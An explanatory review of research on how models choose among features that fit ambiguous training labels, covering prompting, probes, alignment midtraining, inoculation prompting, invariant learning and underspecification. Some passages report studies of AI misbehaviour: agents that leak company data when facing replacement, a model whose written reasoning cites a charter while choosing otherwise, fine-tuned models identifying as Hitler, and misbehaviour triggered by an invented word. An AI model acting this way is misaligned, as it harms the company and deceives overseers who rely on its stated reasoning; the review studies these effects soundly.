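The relative strength of two features doesn't always determine which one a model learns. The model learned mood when it was trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the confident texts were sad and the hedged ones were happy. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

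### Naming the intended feature

The researchers then repeated the contests with a prompt that named one of the two features and said to ignore everything else, and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form. For fine-tuned classifiers, naming a feature shifted the answers toward it in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had been losing, which are the ones that matter in practice. When prompted to distinguish code from prose, the classifier trained on Spanish programs and English essays did so instead of sorting by language. A few features that were already very strong lost ground when named, perhaps because they had little room to gain. Naming also worked for lying in a larger model with 27 billion parameters.

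Stating the task had much less effect on probes. A probe is a simple classifier that leaves the model unchanged and takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. This probe used activations averaged over the whole passage. Its answers barely changed even when the instruction came before the passage, so that the model could take it into account.

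A simplified calculation explains why. Let u be the amount by which feature A shifts the average activations, and v the same for feature B. Both are vectors, meaning lists of numbers. The two classes in the training data differ in both features at once, so the difference between their averages is u + v, and a simple probe scores each text along that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a new text with feature A but not B lies at (u − v)/2. Its score is

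(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2,

which is positive when A shifts the activations more than B does. The probe therefore follows the feature with the larger shift. An instruction could change this only by changing the size of u or v, and in these experiments the activations for the passage hardly changed. Naming the task affected the answer the model gave but not its internal picture of the text.

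A statement of the task can supply the information that the labels lack, but only if the learner can use it. A probe learns only from the labeled examples, so a team could write an excellent specification and still get a probe that detects Spanish instead of the intended feature.

An automated system wrote and ran much of the study's code, and nobody reviewed that code in detail. The researchers are around 80% confident in the overall story, and they think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The result also does not establish how lasting the effect of naming is. A classifier that still has the instruction in its input when it labels a new text may be following that instruction, regardless of what it learned from the labels.

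### Documents before labels

One way around this problem is to give the model the statement during training and leave it out of the test. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a training stage between pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of general text, and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on artificial documents that discuss a Model Spec, a description of how the model should behave and why.

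In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just taste in cheese. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

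This resembles the case of the two teams with one dataset. The labels were the same for both copies, and the documents supplied the reason behind them. Li and colleagues also report that the documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations than with them.

But documents in praise of affordability might make a model favor cheap things whatever it learns about cheese. To show that they changed how the model generalized from the cheese data, we need to compare four versions of the model:

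(documents and cheese − cheese alone) − (documents alone − neither).

Each term is the model's average score for the value being tested, such as affordability. The result is positive if the documents affect this score more when the cheese data follows them.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated this quantity for six models and both values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effect was largest for American values in their Llama model (0.160) and for affordability in a Mistral model (0.199), but the Llama model showed no effect for affordability and the Mistral model almost none for American values. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring and ran each case only once, so a few of the zeros may be due to chance. It seems that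 stating the reason can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but that nobody can yet predict for which models and reasons it will.

### Crews, charters and coins

Baines and colleagues also built their own test around an invented sea-trading world, in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The clerk might follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, or pick the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 examples of the ambiguous fine-tuning data, the crew ranked first under the charter was also the cheapest. The test used cases where these were different crews.

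The table shows the share of GLM-4.5-Air's test choices that followed the charter after the model trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of one kind of document. GLM-4.5-Air has about 110 billion parameters.

| Documents before fine-tuning | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favor the cheapest crew | 2% of examples favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About clerks who follow the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
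| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About clerks who maximize profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

In the first column of results, the share ranges from 5% to 90% depending on the documents, although the labels are the same in every row. The model with the profit documents picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The effect is larger than in the cheese experiment, and the comparison with unrelated documents shows that the model's unaided preference didn't reliably match either motive. However, the documents made almost no difference to the smallest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters, after the same ambiguous fine-tuning.

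The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the two motives conflicted and the answer went against the documents. The charter model's share of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's share of cheapest-crew choices fell from 92% to 46%. In the full results, the profit model still picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice, 46% to 38%, although Baines and colleagues describe the change as a reversal in both directions. The profit model's documents still had a considerable effect, since it followed the charter 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the model with unrelated documents. It was the only model to show much resistance to the conflicting examples. In a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the corresponding charter shares were 78% and 85%.

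Stating the task may still matter, even though 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Those examples were the only ones that could distinguish the two rules. When they all favored the cheapest crew, "pick the cheapest" fitted all 8,192 labels and "follow the charter" fitted 8,028. A learner that treats its labels as correct should then switch to "pick the cheapest", because even one counterexample refutes a rule. The switch is a failure only if the 164 examples were mistakes, and there is no way to tell that from the labels alone. A developer who wants the written charter to prevail over occasional bad examples needs a learner that gives the charter more weight than the labels, which these models did not do.

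The result is harder to explain away in another version of the experiment, where 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favored the charter and 10% favored the cheapest crew. The labels now gave no overall support to either motive, so the documents should have had a good chance of determining which one the model learned, but most of their effect still disappeared.

The same weakness appears in a more realistic setting, though the documents helped more there. Li and colleagues had also used documents to discourage an AI agent that learns it may be replaced from harmful acts such as leaking its company's data. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such acts fell from 68% to 5% after training on the documents and fine-tuning on good conduct. When Baines and colleagues repeated this, reversing 2% of the fine-tuning examples raised the rate from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without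 the documents. Reversing 20% raised it to 67%, close to the model's original rate.

### Rules described but not demonstrated

The researchers also used the charter to test directly whether a specification can cover cases that the examples leave out. Seven of its clauses could decide which crew to pick. The documents included all seven, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. For this test, all the fine-tuning labels followed the charter.

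The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On the two remaining clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them, and the larger Gemma model did so 26% and 37% of the time. Describing the task therefore helped somewhat beyond the examples, but it did not make the models reliable on those two clauses.

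These figures may overstate the effect of describing the task, because about half of the documents worked through a particular case and so resembled examples. In a separate experiment with ambiguous fine-tuning data, the researchers replaced every worked case with general discussion of the same rules. The full set of documents had raised a smaller Gemma model's charter choices from 22% to 65%, but general discussion alone raised them only to 37%. Much of the apparent effect of stating the rules therefore seems to have come from the worked cases.

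An experiment with an invented programming language gave a similar result. The documents described eight of the language's rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them, including the rule that every line ends in two semicolons. As fine-tuning went on, the models used the demonstrated rules more and the other four less.

The models had not necessarily forgotten what the documents said. After training on the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter model answered questions about the clauses about as well as before, and its claims to prefer rules to profit changed little. When the researchers fine-tuned a different model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of providing them, the model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Talking to such a model would therefore be a poor way to check which rule it follows.

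Mentioning the charter by name at test time made no significant difference, but putting its full rules in the prompt made the model follow them more. Anyone who can supply the whole specification with every request may therefore not need the model to have learned it. But long specifications leave out details, as in the example of the boats in two oceans, and the model's behavior in those cases still depends on what it learned.

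Baines and colleagues used few model families, usually trained each version once, and relied mostly on one artificial world. They also note that AI companies may have better methods than those published.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found an even smaller effect. It compares three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One was trained on some 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, one on a similar number about AI systems that choose to behave badly, and one on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training on math and coding problems.

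On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On more varied conversations, the version with good examples and the version with bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version with no such documents. On agentic tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehavior may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the stories end.

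This is good evidence that the effect of such documents can fade, but it is only loosely relevant to ambiguous labels. The documents were stories, articles and lectures about how AI systems act, so they were closer to examples than to a statement of a task. The later training did not provide labels that the documents could help interpret, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues would expect documents to work best when later examples involve the same principles. OpenAI says other kinds of document, including descriptions of a model's specification, might generalize better.

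### Naming a trait to keep it out

The studies so far name or explain the feature that the model should learn, but one can also name a feature that it should not learn. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With no further instruction, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capital letters.

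The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, without changing the questions or answers. When they removed this sentence for the test, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they instead added a sentence about capital letters, the model still answered in Spanish but with ordinary capitalization. The model learned different traits from the same examples, depending on which sentence was added.

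The method also worked when the traits never occurred together. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half were in French, and a model fine-tuned on it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the sentence about Spanish to the Spanish half only, the fine-tuned model reliably answered in French.

Naming a feature made the classifiers in the feature-strength study rely on it more, but naming Spanish had the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior, so that training mainly teaches it to use capitals. This fits their finding that the content of the instruction matters. In experiments on code with hidden security flaws, a prompt that described the flaws prevented wider bad behavior, but a similarly worded prompt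 that left them out did not. In another experiment, they taught a model that one invented character writes in capitals and another in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

It is less clear whether the unwanted trait is gone. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché and Warncke have objected that a fixed instruction may make the trait depend on features of the prompt, so it seems to vanish when the prompt changes. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning could lead a model to identify itself as Hitler, and the researchers added an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person. None of the resulting models identified as Hitler without the instruction, but they did so 90% of the time with it, and close paraphrases also brought the answer back. *Hidden-State Similarity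 Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) similarly concludes that the method makes a trait less common by default but does not make it inaccessible.

For Spanish and capitals this may not matter much, since the developer wanted a model that writes English by default and got one. But it complicates the idea that a statement tells the model what the labels mean. An instruction is part of the input, so it is also a feature, and a model can use it as a cue without using its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model that had learned to associate misbehavior with an invented word. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still set off the misbehavior, though results varied widely between training runs. A model that understood the sentence would have done the opposite, so this one seems to have relied on the word, much as a classifier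 for SNLI can rely on "nobody". This is a practical version of the philosophers' worry that any rule needs interpreting, since training itself can teach a model the wrong interpretation.

### An experiment with the statement removed

These results partly support treating specifications as a source of intention. A statement of the task can decide between two features that fit the labels equally well, as it did for the trading clerks, the fine-tuned classifiers and the Spanish answers. It is much less certain that the model learned the stated task, because it may have learned to respond to the statement or picked up the worked cases in the documents.

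An experiment could separate these possibilities by training copies of one model on the Spanish programs and English essays. Every training prompt would include a sentence stating that the labels depend on language for some copies, a sentence stating that they depend on code for others, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length for the rest. Each copy would then label Spanish essays and English programs three times, once with its original sentence, once with no sentence, and once with the sentence for the other feature.

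If the copies still gave different answers when the prompt didn't state the task, then stating it in training would have affected what they learned from the labels. If they differed only when the prompt stated a task, and they always followed that statement, they would have learned to follow instructions, which is useful but different. A copy that kept using its original feature when the prompt named the other one would be too rigid for a user who wanted to change the task.

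The same experiment should include a pair with a weak feature, such as lying versus emotional tone, since a statement is most needed where the model would otherwise favor the wrong feature. It should present the statement in documents, with and without worked cases, and include copies of the model trained on the documents but not the labels. It should also add a few examples where the two features conflict, half labeled according to each feature, so that the labels still favor neither. If the model learned the stated feature under those conditions, over several training runs and for lying as well as language, we could fairly say that stating the task decides what a model learns. If the stated feature lost its advantage as soon as the conflicting examples were added, as the charter mostly did, developers would have to rely on their choice of examples.

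## Can better-chosen data replace a statement of the task?

In the charter experiment, a small number of conflicting labels outweighed a large body of documents, so developers might work on the data instead of stating the task. They could add examples that separate the features, collect data from several sources, train many models and pick one, or let a teacher choose the examples. All of these can help a great deal, but each depends on information that is not in the labels.

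### Examples that separate the features

One labeled Spanish essay would resolve the ambiguity in the dataset of Spanish programs and English essays, just as one red triangle would in the diagonal dataset. But someone who knows the task has to label the essay, and someone has to suspect beforehand that a model might confuse being in Spanish with being a program.

Knowing which features to separate gets harder as their number grows. Twenty yes/no features can occur in 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. The number of labels needed to single out one rule depends on which rules we consider.

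| What we assume about the rule | Rules to choose from | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| It follows one of the 20 features | 20 | 5 |
| It depends on at most two features | 1,942 | at least 11 |
| It may depend on all the features in any way | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Five labels are enough in the first row because there are 32 five-digit codes of zeros and ones, so each feature can have its own code. We write the first text to have exactly the features whose code has a 1 in first place, the second to have exactly those with a 1 in second place, and so on. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the five labels give the code of the intended feature. In the last row, as in the earlier count, every combination needs its own label.

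Whether five labels are needed or a million depends entirely on an assumption about the rule. A person also chose the list of 20 features and may have left out the one that matters. Gardner and colleagues advise making half of all edits change the label. This avoids picking out particular words, but it relies on independence assumptions that human edits don't meet.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe group distributionally robust optimization, a common way to use separating examples. It concentrates training on the group of examples where the model does worst. Suppose the task is to classify portraits by gender, and 50% show blonde women, 40% dark-haired men, 7% dark-haired women and 3% blond men. A rule based on hair color is right 90% of the time but always wrong in the two small groups. The method would therefore give those groups more weight, which it can do only because someone recorded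 hair color.

Giving unusual examples more weight can also strengthen a shortcut. In another of their cases, the task is to detect cats, and most of the pictures show cats, dogs and people together. A picture of a cat and a dog with no person is unusual. Giving it more weight helps if the model has been relying on people, but if the model has been relying on dogs, it strengthens that reliance. Adding new examples can also introduce new shortcuts. If every fish in the data is in a fisherman's hands, adding pictures of fish in water may teach the model to look for water. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites similar evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others.

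### Data from several environments

Developers don't have to list the unwanted features if they can find data in which those features vary by themselves across environments. An environment is a source of data or a set of conditions, such as one hospital or one review site. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares environments to the control and treatment groups of a natural experiment, because circumstances differ between them while the causal mechanisms stay the same. Developers then try to keep the features whose relation to the label is stable across environments and discard the rest. This can expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of, such as the metal token in the X-rays.

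The method needs to know which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why with two features, which we can think of as the shape and color of a handwritten digit. In one scenario, shape is the stable feature because it matches the label in 75% of images in both environments, while color matches it in 80% of images in the first environment and 90% in the second. In the other scenario, color is the stable feature. It matches the label in 85% of images in both environments, while shape matches it in 80% of images in the first and 70% in the second. The table shows the counts for 1,000 images from each environment.

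| | Both match the label | Only shape matches | Only color matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape stable, environment 1 | 600 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Shape stable, environment 2 | 675 | 75 | 225 | 25 |
| **Shape stable, pooled** | **1,275** | **225** | **425** | **75** |
| Color stable, environment 1 | 680 | 120 | 170 | 30 |
| Color stable, environment 2 | 595 | 105 | 255 | 45 |
| **Color stable, pooled** | **1,275** | **225** | **425** | **75** |

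The pooled rows are identical, so no method that uses only the pooled images and labels can determine which feature was stable. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever the unstable features are related to the label, some other division into stable and unstable features, with at least one of the original unstable features now counted as stable, produces exactly the same pooled data. One such division counts every feature as stable, because we can reproduce any pooled data by drawing all the features first and then drawing the label with the right probability given those features.

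Yet some methods had appeared to succeed without environment labels. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) had a program divide the training data into environments, and the method did well on colored digits. Lin and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the digits, one where shape was the stable feature and one where color was. In the test images, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

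| Training method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when color is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environments inferred by a program | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| True environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The inference method assumes that an ordinary model will rely mainly on the unstable feature. This was true in the first version, where color was both unstable and the better predictor. In the second version, color was still the better predictor but was stable, and the method discarded it. Only training with the true environment labels did well on both versions.

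Lin and colleagues suggest using extra information that is often easy to get, such as the date or place of each example, and work out when this information is sufficient. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reaches a similar negative result for data in the form of networks. It avoids the problem by assuming that the stable and unstable parts always differ in how strongly they are associated with the label.

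Later work shows that even correct environment labels may not be enough. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two stable sets of features, and a third environment eliminated one of them. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, explains why several sets can remain. The direct causes of the label form a stable set, but so does any larger set that adds no effects of the label. The direct causes are the smallest stable set only if the environments differ enough that every set that contains an effect or omits a cause is unstable. Testing for stability is also hard in practice. Two natural tests that should reject a stable set only 5% of the time did so 49% and 100% of the time.

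The variety of the environments the data come from can matter more than the amount of data. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple statistical model that if the unstable features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no sample is large enough to identify the stable ones. One condition that guarantees identification in their model requires at least d − k + 1 environments, where d is the number of features and k the number of stable ones. With 20 features, four of them stable, that means 17 environments, though fewer can be enough when the unstable features vary in a simple way. Zhou, Li and colleagues also show, under an unproved assumption about computational difficulty, that finding the stable features can be computationally infeasible even when the data determine them.

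Someone also has to choose the environments, and this choice adds information about the task. For example, collecting X-rays from many hospitals makes sense if the answer should not depend on the hospital. The method also assumes that people want the stable features, which was not true of the filter for abusive messages.

### Many models that fit equally well

Perhaps developers could leave the data ambiguous, train many models on it and keep the one that learned the right rule. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it and its data leave several rules equally acceptable even though the rules behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an epidemic. In its first days, the number of infected people grows at the rate

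β − 1/D,

where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is how many days the person stays infectious. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Early case counts fit both equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Epidemiologists choose between such possibilities with outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

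Neural networks trained on the same data can generalize differently because training involves random choices, such as the network's initial settings. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs where swapping the subject and object breaks the entailment, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

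D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in several fields. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also repeated the MultiNLI experiment with 100 larger BERT models. The rank correlation between a model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on HANS, the test set with complete word overlap, was 0.07, so picking the model with the best ordinary accuracy would hardly have helped to find one that did well on HANS.

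Later results suggest that small differences between runs may be luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs that did best on one held-out set were only 0.09% better than average on another, so most of their advantage was luck with particular examples. For a larger BERT, the differences were mostly real. Luck of this kind cannot explain a range as wide as 0% to 66.2%.

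Training with different random seeds may never produce a model that uses the intended feature. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, forced models to differ. Their images were collages of four tiles, showing a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a piece of clothing and a house number. In the training data, each tile alone predicted the label perfectly. Each of four test sets kept one tile informative and randomized the other three. A network trained in the ordinary way used only the digit. It scored 99.8% on the test set where the digit was informative and about 50%, which is chance, on the others.

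The researchers then trained eight networks together, with a penalty whenever two of them were sensitive to the same changes in an image. A second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. After further training and combining of models, the best model for each test set scored 85.4% on average. Training directly on data where only the relevant tile was informative gave 85.5%, so the method had recovered nearly everything that could be learned from the four tiles.

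The 85.4% assumes perfect model selection. For each test set, the researchers used the model that did best on it, which they could identify only from the test labels. The second penalty also used unlabeled images in which the tiles appeared in all combinations. On slides of human tissue, the models that did best at one group of new hospitals were usually not the best at another. Teney and colleagues found that they could predict a model's accuracy at the target hospitals almost perfectly from labels for 1% of the slides there, fewer than 1,000.

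In a later textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues recommend this approach of training several models and selecting among them when all the training data are ambiguous but a few labeled examples from deployment are available. They are not convinced that unlabeled examples are enough in general.

### Examples from a teacher

In all of these methods, an example gives information only through its features and label. When a person chooses examples to explain something, the choice is evidence too. Suppose a teacher is thinking of some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 10, 30, 60 and 80 as examples. Most people would guess multiples of ten rather than even numbers, although both fit.

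The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths explained such guesses with the size principle. If the teacher draws n examples at random from the set, with repeats allowed, then

P(examples | set) = (1 / size of the set)^n,

provided that the set contains all the examples. There are 10 multiples of ten up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the examples are

(1/10)^4 / (1/50)^4 = 5^4 = 625

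times likelier if the teacher meant multiples of ten. If the teacher had meant even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence that all four were multiples of ten.

Suppose instead that someone draws four numbers at random from 1 to 100 and happens to get 10, 30, 60 and 80, and the teacher labels each one "yes". The probability of drawing these numbers is (1/100)^4 whatever rule the teacher has in mind, and both rules predict four "yes" labels, so the ratio is 1. The numbers and labels are the same as before. The earlier factor of 625 came from knowing how the teacher chose the numbers, which the labels do not record.

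The size principle also has to be combined with a preference for some rules over others. The set that contains only 10, 30, 60 and 80 is even smaller than the set of multiples of ten, and it makes the examples about 39 times as likely, since (10/4)^4 ≈ 39. People reject this set because it seems contrived, as grue does.

In the Spanish and code example, the principle would give both teams the wrong answer. If the "yes" texts are random draws from what the team wants to detect, the best explanation is that the team wants programs in Spanish, since these are rarer than Spanish texts or programs in general. But a Spanish detector should also accept Spanish essays, and a code detector should also accept English programs. Real annotators don't draw evenly from the task either, as the MC-TACO workers' preference for "how long" showed.

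A good teacher would anticipate the confusion and include a Spanish essay. To do this, the teacher has to know which rules the learner is considering, and the learner can help by asking questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had 388 participants spend five minutes conveying their preferences to GPT-4. The topics were which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. Some participants labeled examples, some wrote a description, and others answered GPT-4's questions or judged borderline cases that it made up. GPT-4 often predicted participants' later answers better when it had chosen what to ask. It made good guesses about which cases were unclear, but it still needed the participants to tell it what they intended.

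### When good data is enough

Data doesn't have to single out one rule, as long as the rules that fit it agree on the inputs that people will actually submit. A wrong rule does harm only when it gives a wrong answer on one of those inputs. If nobody writes film reviews of more than 10,000 words, it doesn't matter whether a model would reverse its answers on them.

Developers can check this with a modest number of labeled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. Suppose they have eight candidate models, and someone who knows the task labels a random sample of real inputs. By the formula given earlier for the sampling gap, about 670 labels are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any candidate that gets them all right is wrong on at most 1% of further inputs from the same source. The developers don't need to know which features the model uses or describe the task to it.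 This may well be enough for a spam filter, since users keep supplying labels by reporting mistakes, and one misplaced email usually does little harm.

However, if the annotators disagree about what counts as spam, the developers will have to write instructions for them, which means stating the task to the annotators instead of the model.

A sample of this kind is not enough when rare errors are serious or fall mainly on one group. A filter could be wrong on only 1% of messages and still remove most harmless posts that contain the word "lesbian". The sample is also not enough if the inputs change before anyone can label new ones, as when a hospital moves its metal token, or if people cannot label the important cases reliably. For example, if a team wants to detect lies but its annotators catch only the obvious ones, more of their labels will train the model to miss skillful lies too.
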